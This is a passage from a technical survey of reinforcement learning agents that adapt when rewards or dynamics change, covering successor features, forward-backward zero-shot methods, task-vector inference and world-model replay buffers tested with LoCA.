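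The extension still adds up rewards for individual steps. A bonus for collecting one object of each colour, for example, depends on what the agent has already collected, so the features would have to include that history.

### When the transitions change too

If a wall appears between cells 2 and 3 of the corridor, the agent's forecasts of leaving by L from cells 3, 4 and 5 become wrong, whatever the reward. *Robust Successor Features* (Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues, 2026) extends the guarantee for GPI to such changes in the transitions. The bound gets weaker as the difference between the old and new transitions grows, and reduces to the existing guarantee when there is no difference. It assumes a linear problem, in which known features determine both the transitions and the rewards.

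Chua, Precup and Richards (2026), in *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features*, study transitions that drift gradually. Their agent keeps several copies of the network weights that produce its successor features. The fastest copy learns from experience, and each copy also moves towards its neighbours in the chain:

θₖ ← θₖ + ηₖ [ gₖ₋₁ (θₖ₋₁ − θₖ) + gₖ (θₖ₊₁ − θₖ) ]

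Here θₖ is the kth copy, ηₖ sets how fast it changes, and gₖ sets how strongly it is linked to the next one. Later copies change more slowly, so they retain what the agent learned over a longer period and pull the faster copies back towards it. The method resembles Anand and Precup's combination of permanent and transient values, but its copies change at more than two speeds.

Chua and colleagues tested it on four simulated bodies whose mass drifted during training, and in a maze where the agent's chance of slipping varied. In both settings, methods that preserved old learning did better than methods that reset parts of the network. With the abrupt changes described earlier, by contrast, replacing little-used units helped. However, they measured only performance, not the networks' ability to learn.

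Applying the method to successor features usually worked better than applying it to Q-values, but Q-values did best when the mass changed only slightly. Using six or nine extra copies worked better than using three, and making ordinary networks larger didn't produce the same gain. However, the extra copies slow training, and the method doesn't work reliably with Adam, a widely used training algorithm that adjusts the step size for each weight.

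These results are mainly about learning under changing transitions, since the reward for the simulated bodies stayed fixed. The agent also trains its successor features only through their product with the current reward weights, which may not make them accurate for other rewards. Under the corridor's weights of (1, 2), for example, the forecasts (0.656, 0) and (0, 0.328) both give a score of 0.656, so matching that score doesn't determine which forecast the agent learns. If the weights return to (4, 2), the first gives the correct 2.62, but the second still gives 0.66. In the maze, the rewards for two coloured boxes swapped several times, but the agent kept training after each swap, so the scores combine what it reused with what it relearned.

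## Training without a reward and receiving it later

An agent that uses generalized policy improvement can only combine policies it learned for earlier rewards. In *zero-shot reinforcement learning*, the agent trains without any reward and must later produce a good policy for whatever reward it receives, with no further learning or planning. Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2022) point out in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* that a designer could in principle achieve this by listing every possible reward, up to some level of precision, and training a separate policy for each. A practical method has to let policies share what the agent learns. For example, an agent that can go from A to B and from B to C already knows most of what it needs to go from A to C.

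Researchers often call these agents *behavioural foundation models*, by analogy with language models that train once on broad data and then handle many tasks. Most of these agents train on a fixed dataset of transitions without rewards. They receive the reward later, either as a formula or as a sample of states with scores.

### The successor measure

If the states are a robot's joint positions, the agent can't store one forecast for each state, and the chance of reaching any exact position is usually zero. The *successor measure* extends the forecast M to such cases by counting visits to sets of states:

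M(s, a, X) = Σₜ γᵗ × P(sₜ₊₁ is in X)

The sum starts at t = 0, when the agent takes action a in state s, and the agent follows a fixed policy after that. X could be all positions in which the robot's hand is within a centimetre of a cup. Unlike successor features, the successor measure doesn't require anyone to choose features in advance, but it still describes only one policy.

### Two networks for a whole family of policies

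Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, introduced *forward-backward representations* (FB), which store the successor measures of many policies in two networks. Each policy has its own *task vector* z, a list of d numbers. The forward network F takes in a state, an action and a task vector, and the backward network B takes in a state. Each outputs d numbers, and their product approximates the successor measure:

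M_z(s, a, x) ≈ F(s, a, z) · B(x) × ρ(x)

Here M_z describes the policy with task vector z, and ρ(x) is the share of the training data in state x. If x makes up 1% of the data and the policy is expected to make 0.2 discounted visits to it, F · B should be 20. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) interprets F as a summary of where the agent will go and B as a summary of the possible routes to a state.

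The policy for z takes the action with the highest F(s, a, z) · z. This looks circular, because F forecasts the behaviour of a policy that depends on F. But this is also what makes the policy optimal. For any reward r, the policy's Q-values are

Q(s, a) = Σₓ M_z(s, a, x) r(x) ≈ F(s, a, z) · Σₓ ρ(x) r(x) B(x)

The sum on the right is the average of r(x)B(x) over the training data, which we can call z_r. It doesn't depend on the state, the action or the policy. If the agent also uses z_r as its task vector, it takes the action with the highest F(s, a, z_r) · z_r, which is the policy's Q-value for that action. A policy that always takes the action with its highest Q-value is optimal, because no change of action in any state would improve it.

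### From scored states to a task vector

In the corridor, suppose one stored transition in ten leaves by L, one in ten leaves by R and the rest end in a cell. The reward depends only on the exits, so two features are enough. Let B be (10, 0) for exit L, (0, 10) for exit R and (0, 0) for every cell. When L drops to 1, someone scores ten stored transitions:

| Where the transition ends | Number | Reward | B | Reward × B |
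|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exit L | 1 | 1 | (10, 0) | (10, 0) |
| Exit R | 1 | 2 | (0, 10) | (0, 20) |
| A cell | 8 | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

The last column adds up to (10, 20), so the average over ten transitions is z = (1, 2). The agent gives this vector to F. In cell 3, F outputs (0, 0.81) for stepping right, which scores 0.81 × 2 = 1.62. For stepping left, F outputs (0, 0.656), because an agent following the policy for z would then turn round and leave by R. This scores 1.31, so the agent correctly goes right, without the rounds of relearning that a single set of successor features needed.

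The average can be wrong when the sample is small. If two of the ten transitions had left by L, the average would have been (2, 2), and the agent would have valued both exits equally. Regressing the rewards on suitably scaled features avoids this error, because one exit of each kind is enough to find the weights 1 and 2. Over the whole training set, the two calculations give the same vector.

The agent can also build task vectors without scoring a sample. Touati and Ollivier use B(g) as the vector for reaching a state g. To make the agent avoid another state on the way, they subtract a multiple of that state's vector. To make it reach the nearer of two goals, they add the goals' vectors. A goal-conditioned network trained only to reach single states can't take such combinations as input.

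### The training loss

FB trains on stored transitions from s to s′ under action a. For each one, the algorithm also draws a random task vector z and an unrelated state x from the data. Touati and colleagues minimize

E[ ( F(s, a, z) · B(x) − γ F̄(s′, π_z(s′), z) · B̄(x) )² ] − 2 E[ F(s, a, z) · B(s′) ]

where π_z(s′) is the action the policy would take next, and the bars mark slowly updated copies of the networks, like DQN's target network. The squared term makes successive forecasts consistent. If F · B for reaching x is 20 from the next state, it should be 18 from the current one at a discount of 0.9. On its own, this term would be smallest if both networks always output zero.

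The other term prevents that by raising the score of the state that actually came next, which is how observations enter the loss. Every transition leads to some state, so the agent learns from every step, whereas a goal-conditioned agent with random goals rarely receives a reward.

Another loss keeps the features in B uncorrelated and of a standard size. Otherwise, training could double F and halve B without changing their product. Touati and colleagues also add a loss that focuses on F(s, a, z) · z, the only product the policy uses.

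FB thus predicts outcomes and trains by bootstrapping, as successor features do. F contains the successor features of a rescaled version of B. According to *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the main difference is that FB learns features and their successor features together, while other methods learn them with separate procedures.

### The first tests

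Touati and Ollivier tested FB in two mazes, on a simulated robot arm, and in the game *Ms. Pac-Man*, where the goals were 148 positions on the screen. With enough features, FB reached goals about as often as a DQN agent trained specifically to reach them. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, the DQN agent learned nothing until the researchers added hindsight replay.

In 2022, Touati and colleagues compared FB with successor features built on ten kinds of learned features, using 13 tasks with ordinary rewards, such as making simulated bodies walk. FB did best and was the most consistent. With good training data, its average score was 85% of that of TD3, a standard algorithm that they trained separately for each reward on the same data. Successor features also did well with one kind of feature, based on how states connect, but the other kinds gave inconsistent results.

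### What a task vector leaves out

A task vector has only d numbers, so it can't describe every reward. FB treats any part of the reward that is uncorrelated with B as zero. In one of the early mazes, an agent with 25 features often stopped right next to its goal because its features distinguished neighbouring positions poorly. Touati and Ollivier showed that an average error of ε in F · B reduces the agent's return by at most 3ε‖r‖/(1 − γ), where ‖r‖ is the largest reward. With a discount of 0.9, rewards up to 4 and an error of 0.01, the reduction is at most 1.2.

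*Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) proved that exact representations need at least as many features as there are combinations of state and action. The corridor has ten such combinations, and a robot has infinitely many. With any fewer features, the predicted Q-values can be arbitrarily wrong for some rewards. This is consistent with the 2021 bound, since ε would be large in such cases.

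The designer therefore has to decide which rewards matter most. If the reward will depend only on the agent's position, B can take only the position as input, as it did in *Ms. Pac-Man*. *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025) shows that one can also train the features directly to maximize expected performance under an assumed distribution of rewards.

### Features based on travel time

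Park, Kreiman and Levine (2024), in *Foundation Policies with Hilbert Representations*, decided to prioritize how long it takes to get from one state to another. They train a network φ to place each state at a point in space, so that the distance between two points equals the smallest number of steps between the states:

‖φ(s) − φ(g)‖ = fewest steps from s to g

They then train a policy to move as far as possible in any direction z, with (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z as the reward for each step. In the corridor, φ can be the cell number, and the two directions are right and left. When given a new reward, the agent finds the direction z that best fits it.

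The equation can't always hold. The distance between two points in space is the same in both directions, but a robot may fall down a step that it can't climb. The equation fails even for a junction with three arms, each one step long. Each end is one step from the middle and two steps from the other ends, so every pair of ends would have to lie on opposite sides of the middle, which is impossible with three ends. Park and colleagues accept an approximation and use φ only to define rewards for a second round of training.

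### Features from predicting the next state

FB and Hilbert policies learn their features by bootstrapping. When the data cover few actions, the policy may choose an action that never appears in the data, and the forecasts for that action then distort the features. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction Is a Strong Baseline for Behavioral Foundation Models* (Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues, March 2026) instead proposed learning features from one-step forecasts, which don't depend on a policy.

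Their method, RLDP, converts a state into features φ and predicts the features of the next few states from the actions the agent took. Its loss is

E[ Σₜ ‖ hₜ − φ̄(sₜ) ‖² ] + λ ‖ E[ φ(s) φ(s)ᵀ ] − I ‖²

where hₜ is the prediction for step t, φ̄ is a slowly updated copy of φ, and λ sets the weight of the second part. The prediction error alone would be zero if every state had the same features. Training didn't fail that badly in practice, but the features of different states did become more and more alike, which shrinks the range of rewards they can express. The second part of the loss keeps the features different, and even a λ of 0.01 significantly improved the results. The agent then freezes the features and learns their successor features by bootstrapping, as before.

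RLDP's benefit was mainly simplicity. Over 16 tasks with varied training data, it averaged 586 points out of a possible 1,000, compared with 576 for FB and 170 for untrained features. Its performance advantage was clearer on narrow datasets, where it beat the other methods on five of six tasks.

Jajoo and colleagues also used a simulated humanoid that receives 358 numbers describing its state and outputs 69 to control its body. In addition to the reward defined by each task vector, training rewarded the humanoid for staying close to recorded human movement. Over 45 tasks, RLDP was competitive with the other ways of learning features. It beat a reference agent that had learned both its features and its policies by interacting with the environment on some tasks, but every method fell short of that agent on others, such as crawling.

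### Forecasts that depend on their own policy

Zheng and colleagues also point out that each update to F in FB changes the policies, which changes the successor measures that F is supposed to match. The standard proof that bootstrapped values converge therefore doesn't apply. FB might still converge, but in a test with three states and three actions, where the researchers could calculate the correct answers, its successor measures were still clearly wrong after 100,000 training steps.

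A proposed remedy, *one-step FB*, learns the successor measure of only the policy that collected the data. The agent then takes the action with the highest score for the new reward. In the three-state test, all the errors fell below one millionth within 40,000 steps, although one-step FB had an easier target to learn.

The agent can improve on the old policy only once, so the result again depends on that policy. Suppose the corridor data came from random steps, with a reward of 1 at L and 2 at R. One round of improvement correctly sends the agent right from cells 3, 4 and 5. But in cell 2, stepping left scores 0.74 and stepping right scores 0.70, because a random walker that stepped right would often wander back to L. The agent therefore leaves by L and earns 0.9, when it could have earned 1.46 by going to R.

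Across ten groups of tasks, one-step FB still did 24% better than FB on average. This figure depends on how well the baseline works, which varies widely between papers. The table shows average scores on four tasks for each simulated body.

| | FB, Zheng and colleagues | One-step FB, Zheng and colleagues | FB, Jajoo and colleagues | RLDP, Jajoo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 400 | 379 | 764 | 624 |
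| Cheetah | 271 | 378 | 377 | 436 |
| Quadruped | 246 | 645 | 554 | 613 |

Zheng and colleagues reimplemented every method with shared settings wherever possible, because earlier papers had reported inconsistent results. But Jajoo and colleagues reported scores for ordinary FB on the walker and the quadruped that were about twice as high as those Zheng and colleagues found. Much of the gain from one-step FB may therefore disappear when ordinary FB has better settings.

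### Choosing which tasks to practise

During training, most methods draw task vectors uniformly from all directions. Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud argue in *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (April 2026) that most of these directions are useless. A body's possible movements are limited, so its behaviour varies along only a few directions in feature space. In a high-dimensional space, a random vector is almost at right angles to all of them, so every policy earns nearly the same reward and the agent can't tell good behaviour from bad.

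They proved that the expected variance of returns between policies is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_d) / d

where the λs measure how much the policies' total features vary in each direction. If behaviour varies in only two directions, with a variance of 1 in each, the result is 0.04 with 50 features and 0.002 with 1,000.

They solve this by taking task vectors from the data. They cut random pieces out of stored trajectories, add up the discounted features in each piece and scale the total to length 1. They then fit a probability distribution to these vectors and draw training tasks from it. This improved performance by 20% on average. It did better than standard training in 13 of 15 comparisons and about equally well in the other two. With 750 or 1,000 features, standard training almost completely failed on two of the three bodies, while the new method remained fairly stable. Mixing uniform vectors back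 in generally reduced performance.

The benchmark tasks, such as walking, running and jumping, require the kind of behaviour found in the data. Bendib and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss behaviour that is possible but rarely recorded. The Doom agent had a similar weakness when its new goal was outside the range it had trained on.

### Finding a better task vector

An agent that has learned a good policy for a reward may still choose the wrong task vector. It usually chooses the vector by least squares, the same regression that finds reward weights for successor features. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tu, Chiang and colleagues, October 2026) showed that least squares can put rewards in the wrong order.

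Suppose a robot can stand in one of three positions, and its two features are the constant 1 and the position number. The data contain 100 states:

| Position | States in the data | True reward | Least-squares prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 50 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 49 | 1 | 0.80 |

The single state with a reward of 10 has little influence on the fit, so the robot goes to position 3. The task vector (4, −1) predicts rewards of 3, 2 and 1. Its squared error is more than twice that of the fitted vector, but the robot goes to the right position when it uses it.

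Tu and colleagues proved that the value lost is at most the largest reward error times the difference between the states the chosen policy visits and those the best policy visits. The agent can therefore do well with inaccurate rewards if they lead it to the right states. Their method, BLS, splits the scored states into a high-reward group G and a low-reward group N. Starting from the least-squares vector, it adjusts z to reduce

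log Σ_G exp(−φ(s) · z) + log Σ_N exp(φ(s) · z)

The first part raises the lowest predictions in G, and the second lowers the highest predictions in N. A penalty keeps the predicted rewards close to the least-squares ones. The networks don't change, and the adjustment takes about a second.

On nine OGBench tasks, where agents navigate mazes or move objects, BLS raised the average success rate for all five kinds of features tested. The rate rose from 40.8% to 44.8% with FB and from 31.1% to 39.1% with Hilbert features. An agent that used Hilbert features and trained directly on reaching goals succeeded 37.7% of the time. On tasks where rewards vary smoothly, the gains were smaller, but BLS improved results on 18 of 20 tasks with simpler bodies and 42 of 45 humanoid tasks. The best weight for the penalty depends on how rare the rewards are, so the user has to choose it.

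One test separates bad guesses from bad policies. Tu and colleagues trained Hilbert policies for a maze with different numbers of features:

| Features | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 74.3% | 59.2% | 25.3% | 9.2% | 22.0% |
| BLS | 87.7% | 87.5% | 82.1% | 79.6% | 82.7% |

The policies in each column are the same, so most of the decline came from choosing the wrong policy. Weak training signals, which Bendib and colleagues blame for poor results with many features, can't explain it.

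*Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues, 2026) corrects the guess in another way. Averaged over starting states, F · B already indicates the ratio between how often a policy would visit a stored state and how often that state appears in the data. If the ratio is 3, the paper's method, ZOL, counts that state's reward three times. It then adjusts z to raise the weighted total, while staying close to the original guess and avoiding extreme ratios. Because ZOL uses only stored states, it can't favour a policy for rewards predicted at states outside the data.

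Asadulaev and colleagues report that ZOL consistently improves on existing methods, but Tu and colleagues found no improvement on average. In their test with FB on OGBench, ZOL succeeded 40.2% of the time and least squares 40.8%. ZOL did much better on a task with several household objects (33.5% compared with 7.6%) and much worse in some mazes.

### Goals that aren't sums of rewards

Some goals aren't defined by a reward for each step. For example, an agent with one state and two actions might have to use both actions equally often. If one action has a higher reward, the best policy always takes it, and if the rewards are equal, all mixtures are equally good. FB chooses a single best action in each state, so it may never produce the required mixture.

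*Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues, February 2026) addressed this by adding a bonus for random behaviour during training. The length of the task vector sets the size of the bonus, so actions are completely random at length 0 and almost free of randomness close to length 1. When the agent receives a new goal, it samples 1,024 task vectors, forecasts which states each vector's policy would visit and picks the policy that best meets the goal.

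Bagatella and colleagues tested this in a simple two-dimensional environment on seven goals, including spreading visits evenly and imitating a random agent. They forecast visits either with F and B or with a separate generative model. The table shows average scores.

| | Forecasts from F and B | Separate generative model |
|---|---|---|
| FB | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Soft FB | 0.63 | 0.89 |

The better forecasts helped at least as much as the new training method. On ordinary rewards for simulated bodies, soft FB performed as well as FB when the bonus was small, so the extra flexibility did little to reduce performance.

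The goal can be any smooth function of how often the agent visits each state on average, but it still can't be the bonus mentioned earlier for collecting one object of each colour in an episode. An agent that collects two orange objects in half its episodes and two blue ones in the rest never earns the bonus, yet it has the same averages as an agent that always collects one of each.

### Improving on the first guess

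If the agent can act under the new reward, it can use what it observes to correct its task vector, z. Asadulaev and colleagues describe two such methods, which Sikchi and colleagues proposed in 2025. ReLA trains a small network to estimate the value of the part of the reward that the features miss, and uses this estimate to adjust z. LoLA tries task vectors close to the initial one. It runs each policy for a fixed number of steps, adds FB's estimate of the reward after that, and moves z towards the vectors that did best. Neither method changes the original networks. According to Jajoo and colleagues, this kind of adaptation improved performance by 10–40% over the initial task vector.

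Learning from new episodes doesn't always help. On the OGBench tasks, Tu and colleagues gave ReLA and LoLA 20 episodes with rewards. Averaged over the five kinds of features, ReLA succeeded 20.8% of the time and LoLA 27.7%. The least-squares guess that both methods started from succeeded 28.7% of the time, and BLS, which used no new episodes, succeeded 35.1%. These tasks give a reward only for success, so an agent that rarely succeeds has little to learn from in 20 episodes.

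An agent can also adapt beyond the original family of policies. Touati and Ollivier suggest keeping F · z as a first estimate of the Q-values and using ordinary Q-learning to learn a correction that starts at zero. The agent then begins with the zero-shot policy and can in principle learn about any reward, including the parts its features can't express.

If the agent isn't told the new reward, it has no scored states from which to make a first guess. Tu and colleagues describe a 2026 method, OpTI-BFM, in which the agent tracks its uncertainty about the reward weights. It follows the policy that would do best under the most favourable weights that fit its observations. If the reward is lower than those weights predict, the agent rules them out and tries another policy.

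## World models: replanning under a new reward

A zero-shot agent has to learn a family of policies before it receives a reward. An agent with a world model can instead learn where each action leads from each state, then calculate how to behave once it receives a reward.

### From one-step forecasts to a plan

When the states fit in a table, the model has two parts: p(s′ | s, a), the estimated probability of each next state, and r(s, a), the estimated reward. After every real step, the agent moves both estimates towards what it observed. These one-step forecasts need no bootstrapping and don't depend on the policy, so after the reward changes, p is as accurate as before, and so is r wherever the reward is the same. Past goals still affect the model because they determined where the agent went, and the estimates may be poor in places it had no reason to visit.

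Planning turns the model into behaviour. The simplest method, *value iteration*, sweeps through all the states repeatedly and sets

V(s) ← maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

This is bootstrapping, as in Q-learning, except that the transitions come from the model. When L drops to 1 in the corridor, the agent changes one number, the reward for stepping left in cell 1. It then needs five sweeps to find the correct value of every cell if it starts from values of zero, or eleven if it starts from the old values, because those have to come down first. In both cases it takes no steps in the corridor, whereas the Q-learning agent took 80.

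When there are too many states to sweep through, agents plan in one of two ways. In *decision-time planning*, the agent searches for a good sequence of actions from its current state, carries out the first few and searches again. In *background planning*, it trains a policy on imagined experience from the model. Murphy gives the Dreamer family as an example of background planning, while the related PlaNet searches at decision time. When the reward changes, PlaNet can use the new reward in its next search, but Dreamer first has to retrain its policy on imagined experience.

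### Models that carry the old goal

Agents that learn from images usually compress each image into a *latent state*, a list of numbers, and predict the next latent state instead of the next image. The information kept in the latent state depends on how the model was trained. In *The LoCA Regret*, van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020) distinguish models trained to predict future states accurately, such as those of PlaNet and Dreamer, from models trained directly on the agent's task, such as MuZero's.

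MuZero (2019) plans with a model that predicts rewards, values and its own choice of actions. *Representation World Model* (2026) describes its training as optimizing the model for planning without reconstructing the observations. Suppose there are worthless coins on the corridor's floor. MuZero's latent state can leave them out, since they don't help predict the reward. If the coins later become valuable, the agent has to learn to detect them and to predict what happens to them. A model trained to predict whole images would already include them.

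Dreamer falls between the two because its model learns both to reconstruct images and to predict rewards. *Reward-Free Continual Adaptation for Resilient Space Robots* (2026) notes that predicting rewards encourages the latent state to capture the task's reward structure. The robot in that paper relies on this when it updates only its transition model after deployment and keeps its old reward predictor, which makes sense only while its goal stays the same.

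At the other extreme, a planning method called PETS has to be given the true reward function instead of learning it. This is an advantage when a reward change is announced, because the user can replace the function, although van Seijen and colleagues count it as a limitation.

### The Local Change Adaptation test

In principle, an agent with a world model should adapt to a new reward as soon as it learns what has changed. Van Seijen and colleagues designed the Local Change Adaptation (LoCA) test to check this. The environment has two exits with the same rewards as in the corridor, 4 at T1 and 2 at T2. The discount is close to 1, so going to T1 is best from almost everywhere. A zone surrounds T1, and an agent that enters it can leave only through T1.

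The test has three phases:

1. The agent trains from starting points all over the environment until it has learned the task.
2. The reward at T1 falls to 1, without any announcement. The agent now always starts inside the zone around T1, so it sees the new reward but nothing of the rest of the environment.
3. The agent again trains from starting points all over the environment, with the reward at T1 still at 1.

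An ideal planner would head for T2 from the start of phase 3, because it already knows the way and has seen that T1 has lost its value. The researchers regularly pause training, start the agent midway between the exits and record how often it reaches T2 in time. The *LoCA regret* is the sum of the failure rates across these tests, multiplied by the number of training steps between tests. An agent that succeeds in every test has zero regret.

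On a grid of 25 by 4 cells, an agent that learned a one-step model and used value iteration had no regret. It still had none with a tenth of the learning rate, or with an irrelevant random variable that made the number of states five times as large. Q-learning had a regret of about 39,500 steps. The test therefore measures the ability to adapt separately from the speed of learning, whereas scores on a single task combine the two.

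The researchers also tested models that predict several steps ahead from only the current state and action. These tests used a weaker planner that updated the value of just one state at a time. The table shows regret in thousands of steps, with and without the first two phases.

| Model | Learning the new task from scratch | After phases 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One step ahead | 43.0 | 1.7 |
| Two steps ahead | 40.3 | 24.9 |
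| Five steps ahead | 34.5 | 34.8 |

Longer forecasts helped the agent learn a single task but left it almost unable to adapt. With the five-step model, nothing it had learned beforehand was useful.

### Why two of three similar learners failed

Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, simplified the test. They measured the average return from starting points across the whole environment, and called a method adaptive if it came close to the best possible return in phase 1 and phase 2. The original measure was unreliable in stochastic environments, where even the best policy sometimes ends up at the wrong exit.

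They compared three learners on a grid where a quarter of moves went in a random direction. All three stored their models and values in tables and updated one value per step:

| Model | State whose value it updates | Adapts in phase 2? |
|---|---|---|
| One step ahead | Chosen at random from all states | Yes |
| One step ahead | The state the agent is in | No |
| Two steps ahead | Chosen at random from all states | No |

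In phase 1 they performed about equally well, so an ordinary comparison on one task would have shown no difference.

The corridor example shows how replanning fails when the agent updates only the state it is in. Let cell 1 be the zone around L. In phase 2 the agent visits only cell 1, whose value falls to 1, while cells 2 to 5 keep their old values of 3.60, 3.24, 2.92 and 2.62. In a test that starts in cell 3, the agent looks one step ahead and moves left to cell 2 because of its outdated value of 3.60. From cell 2, it turns back because cell 3's outdated value of 3.24 is higher than cell 1's corrected value. Learning is switched off during tests, so the agent moves back and forth between cells 2 and 3 until time runs out. Its model is correct, but it never used the model to update the values of the cells outside the zone.

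The two-step learner fails because its forecasts include the old policy's next move. A step right from cell 4 leads to cell 5, where the old policy goes left, so the model forecasts that the agent will end up back in cell 4. Likewise, it forecasts that a step right from cell 3 will end in cell 3. No forecast from cells 1 to 4 ends in cell 5 or at R, so planning can't find a route there, however many sweeps it makes and even if all the rewards are right. The agent corrects its choice only in cell 5, as it did with successor features for the policy "go left", even though this model follows the old policy for only one step and successor features follow it over the whole future.

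In Wan and colleagues' grid, both failing learners mostly moved back and forth and earned nothing. A learner with no model did better in phase 2 because it kept walking to T1 and collecting the reward of 1.

### MuZero, PlaNet and DreamerV2

The first deep-learning agents tested this way did poorly. In 2020, van Seijen and colleagues tested MuZero on a version of Mountain Car, a classic task in which an underpowered cart has to climb a hill. MuZero's best regret was about 2,200 steps, compared with 7,300 for a method without a model. The ideal is zero, and the task is far simpler than the Atari games MuZero had mastered. Wan and colleagues attribute the poor result partly to MuZero's value function, which trains only on states the agent has visited, like the learner that paced outside the zone. PlaNet couldn't learn this task at all, probably because reaching an exit took 80 to 120 steps.

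In 2022, Wan and colleagues tested PlaNet and DreamerV2 on an easier task, in which a simulated two-jointed arm reaches for one of two targets. The agents saw only images. Both learned the original task, but neither adapted in phase 2.

The cause was the replay buffer. When DreamerV2 kept all its experience, the old rewards of 4 stayed in the buffer, and its model continued to overestimate the reward at T1. When the researchers emptied the buffer at the start of each phase and refilled it with 50 random episodes, the model learned the correct reward at T1. But phase 2 supplied no data from anywhere else, so the model's reward predictions for the rest of the environment became completely wrong. An agent with a neural network therefore has to choose between keeping old data that is wrong where the reward has changed and discarding data it needs to predict rewards everywhere else.

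A table doesn't have this problem, since changing one entry leaves the others unchanged. Wan and colleagues also found a linear method that adapted almost perfectly in Mountain Car. Its inputs were sparse, so learning about one state affected only a few others. When they replaced the linear model with a neural network, no buffer size or sampling method they tried made it adapt.

The dilemma arises only because the change is unannounced. An agent that received the new reward as a formula could relabel its buffer.

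### Forgetting only what is nearby

Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, resolved the dilemma by changing which experience the agent discards. Once the neighbourhood of a new transition holds more than a set number of transitions, their buffer drops the oldest one in that neighbourhood, whereas an ordinary full buffer drops the oldest one overall. New visits to T1 therefore replace old visits to T1, and the only records of T2 stay in the buffer.

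The agent needs a measure of which states are neighbours, and distance between images is a poor guide. The agent starts by acting at random and trains a network to map each state to a point in space. Training moves the points for two states closer together if the states are one action apart, and farther apart otherwise. The agent then freezes this network and uses it to measure distances.

With this buffer, a deep-learning agent adapted in Mountain Car and in a small grid world that it saw as images. In Mountain Car it stored about 30,000 transitions, while the best ordinary buffer stored 4.5 million and still failed. In the grid world, very large ordinary buffers worked while they held both enough new rewards from T1 to outweigh the stale ones and enough old data from elsewhere. Performance fell again when the old data ran out.

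PlaNet and DreamerV2 train on sequences, so deleting single transitions would leave gaps. The researchers instead kept the sequences and blanked out the stale rewards, so the model could keep learning the transitions, which were still correct. Both agents now came close to the best possible return in phase 2. DreamerV2 predicted a reward of about 1 at T1, whereas it had predicted about 2.5 with a large ordinary buffer. With a small ordinary buffer it also predicted 1 at T1, but it had forgotten T2.

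Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues point out that exploration was easy in all these tasks and the arm needed only about 25 actions to reach a target. If the transitions also changed, the distances between states could change, and the agent would have to keep relearning those distances. The method also compares every new transition with everything in the buffer.

*Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup, 2024) divides up the model as well. The agent groups states by their rewards and gives each group its own output layer for predicting rewards. In every run it formed three groups: T1, T2 and everywhere else. When the agent receives a reward unlike any it has seen in a group, it deletes that group's stored data, freezes the rest of the model and retrains that one layer. PlaNet and Dreamer adapted much faster with these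 *partial models* than with local forgetting, and used about as much memory and time as the ordinary agents. The advantage also held when rewards were noisy and when the zone around T1 became slippery. However, T1 had its own group because its old reward was distinctive, so the grouping would help less if the reward changed in one small part of "everywhere else".

### Experiments with DreamerV3

Passing LoCA shows only that an agent can adapt to one local change in reward. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* stresses how narrow this is, and adds that resetting between episodes leaves out the problems faced by an agent that never restarts. Several experiments from 2026 use a newer agent, DreamerV3, but most change a robot's dynamics and keep its reward fixed.

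Yang, Thompson and Konidaris (2026), in *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, asked when an agent should discard old data. Suppose it estimates some quantity from n_o old observations and n_f new ones, all with noise variance σ², and the true value has shifted by M. The best weight for the old average is

β = (σ²/n_f) / (M² + σ²/n_o + σ²/n_f)

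They apply this to dynamics, but it works equally well for the reward at L. Suppose there are 100 old observations and 4 new ones, with a noise variance of 1. If the reward falls from 4 to 1, the old data should get a weight of 3%. If it falls by only 0.1, the old data should still get 93%.

They then trained a simulated walker and weakened its motors. The table shows average returns over the next 90,000 frames. The diverse buffer deliberately kept a broad range of past experience.

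| Change | Full buffer | Newest 10,000 transitions | Diverse buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All motors at half strength | 177 | 323 | 387 |
| One motor dead | 232 | 404 | 418 |
| Half strength, on and off | 481 | 290 | 484 |
| No change | 936 | 735 | 816 |

Discarding old data helped after permanent changes but hurt performance when the old conditions came back. The diverse buffer did at least as well as the better of the other two in every case except when nothing changed.

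*Changepoint-Aware World Models* (Yang, 2026) tests an agent that detects a change from a jump in its own prediction error and then discards all but its newest 10,000 transitions. After gravity doubled, this agent's return averaged 323 over the first 30,000 frames, compared with 268 for an agent that kept every transition and 171 for one that restarted its transition model. The restarted agent later almost caught up, while the one that kept everything stayed far behind. When gravity rose by only half, keeping everything worked better, with a return of about 900 compared with 716.

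These changes affected the robot in every state, and it kept visiting all of them. In LoCA, keeping only recent data would cause the same forgetting that Wan and colleagues observed, so these results don't apply to a local change in reward.

*The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* (Nijjer, 2026) found that an accurate model isn't enough for an agent that plans in the background. Nijjer trained small DreamerV3 agents on four grid-world tasks in turn and never deleted any experience. By the end, the agents had largely lost the ability to do one of the earlier tasks, scoring between 0.25 and 0.51 out of 1. But their models still separated rewarded from unrewarded steps in that task as well as when the agents first learned it.

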